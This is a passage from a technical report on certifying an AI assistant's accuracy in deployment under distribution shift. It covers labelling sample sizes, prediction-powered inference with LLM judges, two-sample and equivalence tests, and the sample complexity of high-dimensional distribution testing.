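About 540 verdicts give the same 2.9-point margin as the reweighted forecast, without assuming conditional transportability or overlap and without using the developer's table. That number stays the same however many messages the retailer receives and however complicated they are, but a margin of one point either way would take about 4,900 verdicts. A three-point margin for each of the four categories would take about 1,900 in total, nearly half of them for non-English messages.

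Rare failures require more graded cases. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 random cases would be 0.999^3000, or just under 5%. A deployer that grades 3,000 cases and finds no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. A single failure raises the upper limit to about 0.16%. A system with a true failure rate of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of showing no failures in 3,000 cases, so a deployer that plans to grade exactly 3,000 should expect many systems that are below the 0.1% limit to fail the test.

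Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this problem, which they call certificate availability, in *Available Guardrails*. Their certificates cover selective predictors, systems that act when a confidence score is high enough and otherwise pass the case to a person or decline. The certifier can issue a certificate only if an exact upper confidence limit on the error rate among the cases acted on is below a target. Suppose the target is 10%, the true error rate is 5%, and the certifier accepts a 5% chance of any false certificate. The certifier then needs 179 graded cases for an 80% chance of certifying one group. Certifying fifty groups at once takes 450 cases per group, because the certifier has to divide the permitted 5% among them. If the true error rate in those groups is 9%, the certifier needs 13,407 cases per group.

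The gap between true performance and the promised standard therefore matters far more than the number of groups. One of their systems decides whether a language-model agent should execute a tool call. With precision certified at 80%, meaning that at least 80% of the calls it acts on are correct, it could act on 79% of calls. At 90% precision, it could act on only 17%.

### Adding an automated judge

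Human verdicts are expensive, and a language model can grade thousands of answers cheaply. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the two. The judge grades a large sample of the retailer's answers, staff grade a small random sample, and the judge also grades that small sample so that its mistakes are measurable. The estimate is

accuracy = judge's pass rate on the large sample + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the small one,

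with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If the judge passes 88.3% of answers but is too generous by 3.5 points on those the staff also graded, the estimate is 84.8%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, so the judge's quality affects only the precision. It also gives a formula for the estimate's exact variance. The table applies that formula to a retailer with a true accuracy of 84.8%, 500 human verdicts and 20,000 more answers graded only by the judge. The human verdicts alone would give a margin of error of 3.1 points.

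| Judge | Correct answers it passes | Wrong answers it fails | Raw pass rate | Margin with PPI | Margin with PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 50% | 75.4% | 4.3 points | 3.0 points |
| Fair | 97% | 60% | 88.3% | 2.6 points | 2.4 points |
| Good | 98% | 85% | 85.4% | 1.8 points | 1.7 points |

The weak judge makes basic PPI less precise than the staff verdicts alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a number λ, chosen from the data to minimise the variance. For a useless judge, λ is near zero, so the method is essentially never worse than using human labels alone. With the good judge, each human verdict is roughly as informative as three without it. With the fair judge, the retailer needs a few hundred fewer verdicts.

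*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which adapts the method to search results, notes that each extra judged example reduces the variance without adding bias. But the variance can fall only so far. With the fair judge and 500 staff verdicts, grading a million more answers would barely change the margin, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's bias.

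The guarantee requires the human-graded answers to be a random sample of the deployment's answers. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) list this among the method's core assumptions in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*. When the chance of getting a label depended on the outcome, every method they tried was biased, including the classical one that uses only human labels. They also warn against "double-dipping", which here would mean tuning the judge on the same verdicts that later correct it. This makes the judge look more accurate than it is and the interval too narrow.

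It is tempting to skip the retailer's own labels and correct the judge with the developer's, but PPI++ failed when Guerdan and colleagues used it that way. A different correction seems to offer a way round this. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adjusts the pass rate for the judge's sensitivity, the share of correct answers it passes, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it fails:

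accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The paper shows that the estimate stays valid when the test data differ from the calibration data, if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct.

This can fail if, for example, the fair judge has never been told about the 14-day refund policy. It then passes the outdated refund answers as often as before, so its pass rate at the retailer is still 88.3%. Correcting that rate with the developer's sensitivity of 97% and specificity of 60% gives an estimated accuracy of 84.8%, but true accuracy is 81.6%. The judge's specificity at the retailer has dropped to about 50%. Nobody can discover this from its verdicts alone, so the argument about retailers A and B still applies when a judge's verdicts are added to the evidence.

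Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the reuse of one calibration for several models. He shows that any mismatch in calibration biases the corrected comparison by an amount proportional to 1/J, where J (Youden's J) is the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so the error is larger when the judge is weak. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, and one comparison that used a shared calibration confidently ranked the wrong model higher. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing a calibration, though this uses some of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

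### An experiment with both kinds of shift

*Available Guardrails* also directly tests what reweighting and fresh labels can repair. Priye and colleagues certified selective predictors on CLINC150, a public set of requests to a virtual assistant, and changed the deployment data in two ways. One change increased the share of out-of-scope requests, which the assistant isn't built to handle. The other left the inputs unchanged and turned some of the predictor's confident correct outcomes into errors. The target was 90% precision among the requests the predictor acted on.

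| Change in deployment | Response | Precision | Share of requests acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Keep the old threshold | 75.3% | not stated |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight with the true ratios | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight with estimated ratios | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Outcomes changed, 5% severity | Recalibrate on new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
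| Outcomes changed, 10% severity | Recalibrate on new labels | none certified | 0% |

Reweighting corrected for the change in mix when the researchers supplied the true ratios, but the predictor could then act on fewer than half of the requests. A deployer would normally have only ratios estimated by a classifier. With those, precision improved but stayed below the target.

Reweighting had no effect when only the outcomes changed, because the inputs were as common as before and every importance weight was therefore 1. Recalibrating with new labels restored the precision at the milder level, but again greatly reduced the number of requests acted on. At the more severe level, recalibration failed, but safely, because it certified nothing.

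Priye and colleagues also ran a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic and checked two signals at 40 points in time. When outcomes changed at 2.5% severity, it raised an alarm within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. The monitor needed a strict alarm threshold at each check to keep false alarms rare overall. Small conditional shifts can therefore go undetected for a long time even when the deployer collects some labels. The experiment changed the outcomes artificially, so it doesn't indicate how often shifts of this size occur in real deployments.

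### When labelling is cheaper, and when it is impossible

At five minutes per verdict, 540 verdicts would take the retailer's staff 45 hours. To argue from matching inputs instead, the retailer would need the developer's results by category, a reason for each missing arrow in its diagram, and a sensitivity analysis with a defensible range. The resulting forecast would still depend on an untestable assumption. When the goal is to estimate average accuracy and a reviewer can judge each output on the spot, labelling would probably take less work and be more convincing.

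A shared validation set becomes more attractive when many deployers use the same system. A thousand retailers would need about 540,000 verdicts in total, while one large validation set with detailed categories could serve them all if conditional transportability held. A sensible compromise may be for each retailer to label a small sample to check its forecast. With 150 verdicts, the margin of error is nearly six points, which is too wide for most certificates but narrow enough to reveal a large failure of conditional transportability.

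Some outcomes become known too late to help with certification. The heart-surgery model predicts death within ten years, so a hospital that waited for labels would be certifying the model for patients it treated a decade ago. It could use deaths in the first year instead, but it would have to assume that early deaths relate to later ones as they did in the validation population.

Other harms are too rare to rule out by grading a small sample. To show with 95% confidence that a harm occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 cases, a deployer needs about 300,000 graded cases with no harm. An automated filter can send suspicious cases to reviewers, but the bound also has to cover the cases the filter misses. If reviewers find no harm in a random sample of 3,000 unflagged cases, the harm rate among all unflagged cases could still be as high as 0.1%, which is 100 times the limit.

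Competent reviewers also disagree on some questions, such as whether a reply to a distressed customer was appropriate. More labels would give a more precise estimate of how often a particular panel approves such replies. Certifiers could report that estimate if they named the panel and gave its instructions, but they couldn't certify that the replies were appropriate by a standard independent of the panel.

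## Statistical tests for a shift in inputs

The retailer can use its log to check whether customers' messages look different from the validation prompts, though not whether the assistant's answers are right. The standard tool is a two-sample test, which assesses whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. Its null hypothesis is that p(x) = q(x) for every input x. The analyst computes a statistic that tends to be large when the two samples differ, and then a p-value, the chance of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. At the usual 5% level, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05.

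These tests look for differences. A certificate needs evidence that any difference is small, which is harder to get.

### How the main tests work

The simplest approach tests one feature at a time. For a numeric feature such as message length, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the share of each sample at or below every possible length and records the largest gap between the two shares. If 60% of validation prompts and 45% of the retailer's messages have at most 50 words, the gap is at least 0.15. The p-value is calculated from the gap and the sample sizes. With 2,000 prompts and 1,000 messages, a gap above about 0.053 is significant at the 5% level. For a categorical feature such as language, a chi-squared test compares the counts in each category.

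An analyst who tests 20 unrelated features at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if none of them has shifted. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so the analyst reports a shift only if the smallest p-value is below 0.0025 (0.05/20). This keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5% or less however the features are related, but it misses more real shifts than necessary when they are strongly correlated. *Approximation Theorems for High-Dimensional Canonical U-Statistics* (2026) reports a simulation with 20 strongly correlated features in which a correction that uses the correlations detected a small shift in one feature 31% of the time, compared with 19% for Bonferroni. The difference was small when the features were uncorrelated.

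Like raking, separate tests can also miss a change in how features occur together. For example, two populations can have the same share of non-English messages and the same share of messages from new customers, but new customers may send all the non-English messages in only one of them, so neither test would detect the difference.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole inputs. It uses a kernel, a function that gives each pair of inputs a similarity score, typically near 1 for close embeddings and near 0 for distant ones. The squared statistic is

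MMD² = average similarity within P + average similarity within Q − 2 × average similarity between P and Q.

If populations P and Q are identical, prompts from P are on average as similar to prompts from Q as they are to other prompts from P, and the terms of MMD² cancel. For the support assistant, a crude kernel could score 1 for two prompts of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The average similarity is then 0.365 within the developer's mix, 0.260 within the retailer's and 0.235 between them, so MMD² is 0.365 + 0.260 − 2 × 0.235 = 0.155.

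To judge whether such a number could be chance, the analyst usually shuffles the data. The procedure in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (2021) is close to this:

1. Pool the two samples and compute the similarity of every pair once.
2. Compute the statistic with the true labels, "P" or "Q".
3. Reassign the labels at random, recompute the statistic from the same similarities, and repeat many times.
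4. Compare the true statistic with the shuffled ones.

If 12 of 999 shuffles give a statistic at least as large as the one from the true labelling, the p-value is 13/1,000, because the true labelling counts as one of the arrangements. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) notes that permutation tests keep their false alarm rate at any sample size, as long as the pooled data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely under the null hypothesis. Message logs can easily violate that condition. Seegmiller and Preum found templated, repetitive prompts among WildChat's high-volume users. If one customer sends the same request 200 times, a test that treats those messages as independent will reject the null hypothesis too readily. Taking one message per customer avoids this, but the test then compares customers rather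 than traffic.

With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, MMD detects any difference between two distributions. With realistic amounts of data, its ability to detect a difference depends heavily on the kernel. *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025) calls standard MMD extremely sensitive to this choice, and shows that a very wide kernel, one that counts even distant inputs as similar, reduces the test to squared distances. The test then compares only the two average embeddings, so it would miss a deployment population with the same average but much more variety.

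The kind of classifier used to estimate importance weights can also test for a shift. The analyst trains it on half of the pooled data to predict which population each input came from, then counts its correct predictions on the other half. If the populations are identical and equally represented, no classifier can do better than guessing. For the support assistant, the best classifier that sees only the kind of prompt would assign non-English prompts and complaints to the retailer and the rest to the developer. It would be right 65% of the time, or about 260 times in 400 predictions. The chance of getting at least that many right by guessing is about one in a billion.

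A classifier also picks out the inputs that look most typical of deployment, which helps people see what has changed. But training it uses up half the data, and it misses any difference it fails to learn.

### Which test detects what

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019) ran an early systematic comparison of these tests for machine learning. They altered two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class. They counted how often each test detected the change at the 5% significance level.

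| Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS tests on the model's predicted probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 28% | 55% | not run |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained network | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the deployed model's predicted probabilities worked best overall, and the deployer already has them. With 1,000 images, it still missed three in ten of the altered datasets.

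Detection rates vary widely between types of shift, which the averages don't show. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) closely reproduced the benchmark and reported results for each type. On CIFAR-10 photographs with adversarial changes, which make a classifier fail while barely altering the pixels, KS tests on pixels detected nothing at 1,000 images and MMD detected 7%. On adversarial changes to both collections, Rabanser and colleagues detected 83% with KS tests on predicted probabilities. For a language-model assistant, the analogous test would compare its answers as well as the prompts. This may show that the assistant is behaving differently, but not whether its answers are wrong.

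Recent comparisons don't agree on a best test. Pullu and colleagues also used artificial data streams in which the features keep their distribution but their relation to a label changes. Tests that compared whole rows, label included, detected the change in all five families of streams, while KS tests run column by column missed it completely in two. A deployer without labels could not have run either kind of test. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, used census data in which only people's ages shifted. KS tests raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with a shift, a classifier on up to 46%, and MMD with its default kernel on almost none. That was one small experiment, but its result is compatible with the earlier one because column-by-column tests are good at finding a shift in a single column.

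*Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) describes classifier tests as often weaker than MMD tests. In *High-dimensional two-sample testing* (2026), MMD did relatively well on one benchmark dataset, and a nearest-neighbour test did better on another. Nearest-neighbour tests count how often an input's closest match comes from its own sample. In *ASK-NN* (2026), Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev adapt this idea to a language model's internal states and find the resulting test competitive with kernel tests.

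A deployer monitoring drift for its own benefit has good reason to pick a sensitive test, but one seeking a certificate has an incentive to pick the least sensitive test because it is the easiest to pass. The certifier should therefore fix the test, the features and the kernel before anyone looks at the data.

### Why passing is not certifying

Suppose a new deployer has logged only 30 messages. Of all its customers' messages, 15% are non-English, compared with the developer's 5%, and correspondingly fewer are about billing. If accuracy within each category is the same as in validation, the assistant's overall accuracy is 2.6 points lower for this deployer. An analyst testing for an increase in the non-English share at the 5% level needs at least five non-English messages in the log to reject the hypothesis of no increase. The log will contain fewer than five 52% of the time, so the deployer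 is more likely than not to pass, and it would be even more likely to pass with less data.

With large samples, a test can detect a shift too small to matter. Suppose a developer has 100,000 validation prompts and a deployer compares them with 100,000 of its own. The only difference is that the deployer has 51% billing and 29% technical prompts instead of 50% and 30%. A chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.000006, yet the change in mix raises accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, observe that, in practice, a test of exact equality always rejects once the sample is large enough, because no two real populations are exactly the same.

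A test can detect a shift that doesn't reduce a model's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found an example in MNIST, whose training and test images are supposed to be a random split. Their method detected a shift between the two sets, and a KS test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, but when the researchers checked for harm, they found that this made no difference to the classifier. They got a similar result with photographs of objects on a turntable, where one sample showed the objects from 0 to 175 degrees and the other from 180 to 355. The tests easily detected the difference, but accuracy didn't suffer.

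Pullu and colleagues used a larger example, a table of 137.5 million rows from the e-commerce company Trendyol. They compared 50 consecutive blocks of the table with a fixed reference sample, after artificially changing a label in some of the blocks. Three of their five tests flagged 98% to 100% of the unaltered blocks. The column-by-column KS test did so because some columns behave like ID numbers, whose values differ between almost any two stretches of the table. After they set its threshold using blocks known to be unchanged, an MMD test flagged only 3.2% of the unaltered blocks and 80% of the strongly altered ones. A deployer seeking its first certificate can't calibrate a threshold this way, because it has no deployment data that it knows to match the validation conditions.

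### Making a mismatch the hypothesis to refute

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof by taking as its null hypothesis that the two populations differ by at least a margin θ. A deployer may claim a match only after rejecting this hypothesis, so the 5% significance level limits how often deployers wrongly claim a match. A deployer with too little data fails to reject the null hypothesis and gets no certificate.

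Liu and Gandy describe the simplest version, the two one-sided tests. If the margin for accuracy is two points, the analyst tests whether accuracy in deployment is lower by two points or more, tests separately whether it is higher by two points or more, and claims equivalence only after rejecting both. At the 5% level this is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. (A certificate that only has to rule out a fall needs just one of the tests.)

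The router manufacturer's customers send only technical questions, so it would fail any sensible test of equal inputs. But the model's accuracy on those questions is forecast to be 92%, which is 0.15 points above the developer's overall figure, with a 90% interval for the difference from −1.4 to +1.7. The manufacturer therefore passes the equivalence test, assuming that accuracy on technical prompts carries over. If the developer had tested only 500 prompts, with the same proportions and accuracies, the interval would run from −2.9 to +3.2 and the manufacturer would fail the equivalence test.

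Liu and Gandy extend the idea from averages to whole distributions, using MMD as the distance. Their recommended test first measures the MMD between the two samples. It then resamples each dataset from itself many times, to estimate how far a sample of that size tends to lie from its own population. The analyst adds the two sampling distances in each round and finds the value η that the total exceeds only 5% of the time. The populations count as equivalent if

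measured MMD + η < θ.

This works because the true distance can't be larger than the measured distance plus the two sampling distances. The rule is cautious and sometimes misses real matches. Liu and Gandy also tried a version based on a normal approximation. It finds more of the real matches, but it made too many false claims of equivalence when the margin was small and when they mixed handwritten threes into a sample of ones.

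The choice of the margin θ matters more than either refinement. In clinical trials, regulations sometimes set the margin. Liu and Gandy also propose deriving it from the data, by making it wide enough that the test has, say, an 80% chance of passing two identical populations. This is a reasonable way to avoid experiments that would probably fail even if the populations matched, but it sets a poor standard for certificates. The margin widens as the sample shrinks, so a deployer that logged fewer messages would face a more lenient test. The margin should depend on how many extra errors users can tolerate, which requires converting a distance between inputs into a gap in performance.

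### The total variation bound

Total variation distance allows such a conversion. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two mixes:

TV = ½ Σ |q(x) − p(x)|.

For the retailer, this is half the sum of 30%, 0%, 5% and 25%, or 0.30. This means 30% of the developer's prompts would have to change category to produce the retailer's mix.

Under covariate shift, the performance gap is Σ [q(x) − p(x)] × r_P(x). With errors between 0 and 1, this sum is largest if the assistant always fails on the kinds of prompt that become more common and never fails on those that become rarer. The sum is then the total increase in the shares that grow, which is the total variation distance. Reversing the two gives the largest possible improvement, so

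|R_Q − R_P| ≤ TV.

The bound holds for any system, even an untested one, but it is nearly useless here. The lower bound on the retailer's accuracy is 62%, while the change of mix actually lowers it by 7 points. For the router manufacturer, the distance is 0.70 and the actual gap is 0.15 points.

To prove a two-point margin this way, a deployer would have to show that the distance is below 0.02, but sampling noise alone can exceed that. If a deployer had exactly the developer's mix and compared 1,000 of its messages with the 2,000 validation prompts, the measured distance would still average about 0.024. Even with only four categories, reducing the average noise to 0.01 would take about 7,500 inputs on each side. Recording more detail makes covariate shift more plausible, but it can only increase the distance. Two samples of free text share almost no messages word for word, and the number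 of messages needed to compare them grows quickly with the number of features (see the next section).

Knowing something about the errors helps a lot. The differences q(x) − p(x) add up to zero, so subtracting the same constant from every error rate leaves the gap unchanged. If the error rates all lie between a and b, the bound therefore shrinks to

|R_Q − R_P| ≤ (b − a) × TV.

The assistant's error rates range from 4% to 30%, a spread of 0.26, so the bound is 0.26 × 0.30, or 7.8 points. This is close to the true gap of 7 points because most of the retailer's excess prompts are in the category with the highest error rate, and all the prompts it lacks are in the category with the lowest. The router manufacturer's bound is still 18 points. Anyone who knows the error rate of each category can calculate the gap directly, so the formula is useful mainly when a developer publishes its mix and the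 range of its accuracies but not the accuracy for each category.

MMD has a similar bound, with a multiplier that depends on how sharply the error rate varies between neighbouring inputs. Nobody knows that multiplier for a language model, and it may well be large. For example, "Can I return this after two weeks?" and "Can I return this after three weeks?" have almost the same embedding, but under a 14-day refund policy an assistant that always says yes is right about the first and wrong about the second.

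### Testing only what predicts error

Only prediction error modifiers affect the forecast, so the test can be limited to them. The most direct method is to use the validation labels to predict each input's chance of error, then compare the average prediction in the two samples. With the four categories as features, the averages are 8.15%, which is the developer's measured error, and 15.2%, which is the retailer's reweighted forecast. An equivalence test on predicted error is therefore the same as an equivalence test on the forecast. It reduces many features to one number with a meaningful margin, but it misses the same changes the forecast misses, such as a change from Spanish to Polish within the non-English category.

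*Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025), which concerns network traffic classifiers, weights each feature's shift by the feature's importance to the model, on the grounds that unweighted methods raise too many false alarms. But a feature's importance to the model's output is only a rough guide to whether a shift in it affects accuracy. A customer's language completely changes the text of the assistant's answer but might not change how often the answer is right. A more dangerous case for a certificate is a feature that the model ignores but that may determine whether the answer is correct, such as whether the customer bought from a marketplace seller.

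The Detectron, introduced in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), needs no labels from deployment. It trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed one on its original data and disagree with it on the new inputs. If the original data determine how the new inputs should be classified, the new classifiers will struggle to disagree. If they can disagree much more than they could on fresh inputs of the original kind, the deployed model is probably extrapolating. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) describes the method as strongest with fewer than 100 samples, which would suit a deployer with a short log. However, the Detectron was designed for classifiers. Training many variants of a large language model to disagree about customer messages would be a different task and take much more compute.

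With a few labels, the deployer can look for harm directly. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes a sequential method that raises an alarm when the model's error rises, rather than whenever its inputs change. Such methods belong with monitoring. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that a classifier most confidently assigns to deployment, then checking the model's accuracy on those. In their experiments, this separated harmful shifts from harmless ones with few labels. For the retailer, many of the selected messages would probably be in Polish. This is a good way to find a problem, but the selected messages are not a random sample, so the model's accuracy on them doesn't estimate its average accuracy across the retailer's messages.

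### Shifts in real prompts

Seegmiller and Preum's LENS study is one of the larger attempts to test how well measured shifts track performance on real traffic. They divided English prompts from WildChat by period, user group and location, then paired the divisions to make 192 settings, each with one division as the source of training prompts and another as the target. The user groups were based on when people began using the service and how many prompts they sent per day.

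The experiment used 81 models, made by tuning three base models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 training sets. In every setting, a tuned model was compared with an "oracle", the same base model tuned on prompts from the target. Both answered 100 target prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better or declared a tie.

The study used four measures of shift. MAUVE clusters the prompts' embeddings and compares how often each cluster occurs, with values near 1 for similar sets. The Δ-score is the chance that a target prompt is more typical of the training set than a training prompt is, so 0.5 means no shift. BLEU counts shared word sequences. Perplexity measures how poorly the tuned model predicts the target prompts. It was hardly informative, because pairs of user groups scored as less shifted than pairs of random samples.

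| Comparison | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periods | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User groups | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Locations | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random samples | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | not run | not run | not run |

The headline 73% is the average of these three head-to-head loss rates, not a fall in accuracy. A model could lose 87% of its comparisons and still get as many answers right as the oracle, if the oracle's answers were usually a little fuller or better formatted. A certificate also needs R_Q − R_P, which compares one model's performance on two populations, whereas LENS compares two models on one population. The results are evidence that tuning on the target users' prompts helps, but much weaker evidence of how far a validated model's accuracy would fall.

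Within each type of comparison, larger shifts tended to go with more losses. As the gap between the training and target periods grew, MAUVE fell and the loss rate rose. Prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar for two locations (MAUVE of 0.54), and the model tuned on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of the time in California, compared with an average of 88% across locations. Seegmiller and Preum describe these as correlations but give no coefficients.

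The relation between MAUVE score and loss rate does not hold across types of comparison. By MAUVE, user groups differed less than periods did, yet their loss rate was twice as high. User groups and locations had almost the same loss rate, with MAUVE scores of 0.61 and 0.05. The study's design may partly explain this. When the training period ran up to month 2 and the target was month 5, the oracle was trained on data from months 0 to 5, so the two models' training pools overlapped. For user groups and locations, the pools were separate. Comparing two models tuned on separate samples of the same pool head to head would have been a useful control, but the study has none for the loss rate.

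Some of the shift between locations may also simply be a difference in language. The researchers kept only conversations classified as English, but one of the study's example prompts from Paris is in French.

On these averages, a certifier that accepted any deployment with a MAUVE score above 0.6 would have approved the shift between user groups and rejected the shift between periods, even though the tuned models did far better relative to the oracle on the shift between periods.

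## Why high-dimensional inputs defeat a general test

A certifier who doesn't trust any one similarity score could ask for a test that covers every feature of the prompts and every combination of features. Theorists have worked out how much data such a test needs, and for text it is far more than any deployer could collect.

### How much data a general test needs

*Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, 2022) surveys the field that studies this question. A typical problem involves distributions over k possible outcomes, with no assumption about which outcomes are common. A test that compares two unknown distributions must accept at least two thirds of the time if they are identical, and reject at least two thirds of the time if their total variation distance is more than ε. If the distance lies between zero and ε, the test may accept or reject.

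Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, give the number of samples that the best possible test needs, up to a constant factor, as

max( k^(2/3) / ε^(4/3), √k / ε² ).

Suppose the retailer describes each message by 40 yes/no features, such as whether it is in English, whether the customer is new and whether it mentions a refund. There are 2^40 possible combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. With ε = 0.1, the test needs about 2.3 billion messages from the retailer by this formula, and as many prompts from the developer. At 1,000 messages a day, the retailer would need more than 6,000 years to collect them. This figure is rough because the formula leaves out a constant, but collecting even a hundredth as many messages would take about 60 years.

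Being right two thirds of the time is also a low standard for a certificate. A certifier can reduce the error rate by repeating the test on fresh data and taking the majority verdict. Under Canonne's general bound, reducing it to 5% this way takes 54 times as much data, although some problems need less.

The numbers are so large because a test that assumes nothing about the outcomes has to rely on seeing some of them repeat. If all 1.1 trillion combinations were equally common in validation but the retailer's customers used only a random half of them, the total variation distance would be 0.5. If the assistant failed on exactly that half, its error would be 50% in validation and 100% at the retailer.

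Each feature would still be "yes" about half the time in both populations, so testing features one at a time would find no difference. The developer's 2,000 prompts and 1,000 of the retailer's messages would almost certainly be 3,000 different combinations, just as they would be if the populations were identical. Repeats would be twice as common in the log as in validation, but a million messages would contain only about one repeated pair on average. This is why the formula includes √k, which is about a million here. The larger k^(2/3) term is there because both distributions are unknown, and a few common combinations can produce enough repeats to hide the difference.

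### Passing populations that are merely close

This test would protect users, since it usually rejects a population that is far from the validation population. But a deployer can rely on passing only if its population is identical to the validation population, and no real deployer's is. A useful certificate needs a tolerant test, which accepts if the distance between the two populations is at most ε₁ and rejects if it is at least ε₂.

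Tolerance is expensive. If both thresholds are fixed, the number of samples grows as k/log k, which is only slightly less than the number needed to learn the whole distribution. Canonne and colleagues show that tolerance adds at least

(k / log k) × max( ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)² )

to the plain requirement, again up to a constant, and that a test exists within a factor of log k of this. For the 40 features, accepting distances up to 0.033 and rejecting those above 0.1 would take more than 100 billion samples. Dividing both thresholds by five, to prove a two-point margin on error from the distance alone, multiplies that by 25.

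A test designed for the plain problem tolerates some difference without needing more samples. By the same formulas, with 40 features and ε = 0.1, it tolerates a distance of about 0.00002. The harmless change in the previous section, from 50% to 51% billing prompts, is a distance of 0.01, about 500 times as large.

### What structure can buy

A certifier who can assume something about how the features are related needs far fewer samples. *Testing Product Distributions* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2020) collects the results for features that are independent of each other within each population. Forty shares, one per feature, then fully describe a population, so the sample size depends on the number of features and not the number of combinations.

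Testing is also feasible when features depend on each other in limited ways. In a Bayesian network, each feature depends directly on a few others, called its parents. *Testing Bayesian Networks* (Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2016) shows that the number of samples needed grows exponentially only with the largest number of parents any feature has. The table applies the formulas to 40 yes/no features with ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and, for the networks' tolerant tests, logarithmic factors. The tolerant tests accept distances up to ε/3.

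| Assumption about the features | Plain test | Tolerant test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 billion | over 100 billion |
| At most 10 parents each, known network | 20,000 | 8 million |
| At most 3 parents each, known network | 1,800 | 64,000 |
| Independent | 630 | 8,000 |

If each feature has at most three parents, the algorithm in *Entropy Equivalence Testing* (2026) only has to compare the two populations on every group of four features. There are 91,390 such groups, but each has only 16 possible combinations of values, and the algorithm can use the same samples for all of them.

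The tests assume the structure, so a certifier has to justify it separately. The features of customer messages are plainly not independent, and assuming they are would reduce the test to comparing features one at a time, which misses changes in how they occur together. A known network is more plausible for a table of customer records than for text, where a product named in the first sentence can determine what "it" means in the last. If the network is unknown, testing can lose much of its advantage over learning the distribution, even with one parent per feature. A network with enough parents per feature can represent any distribution, but testing then requires exponentially many samples again.

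*Tolerant Testing of High-Dimensional Samplers with Subcube Conditioning* (Kumar, Meel and Pote, 2023) avoids structural assumptions by letting the test request samples with chosen features fixed, such as a refund question in Polish from a new customer. The number of requests grows as the cube of the number of features and the fifth power of 1/(ε₂ − ε₁). With 40 features and thresholds of 0.05 and 0.1, the main term is about 200 billion. A developer could request such samples from a prompt generator, but a retailer can't make its customers send messages with chosen features.

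### Kernel tests in many dimensions

*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) argues that kernel tests such as MMD also lose power as the number of dimensions grows, even though they use similarity between inputs and don't need exact repeats. The error in estimating MMD from a sample has a bound that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, and the paper argues that this has misled people. The estimate may be equally accurate in any dimension, but MMD itself shrinks, which makes it harder to distinguish from zero.

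Their main example compares two bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, whose centres are one standard deviation apart in a single coordinate. Adding coordinates that don't differ leaves the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how distinguishable two distributions are, at 0.5. With the usual choice of kernel width, however, MMD² is approximately

1 / ((d + 2) × e),

where d is the number of dimensions and e is about 2.72. It falls from about 0.03 with 10 dimensions to about 0.0004 with 1,000. In their simulations, the chance of detecting the difference fell with d for every kernel width they tried. A kernel that is too narrow is worse, because MMD² then shrinks exponentially.

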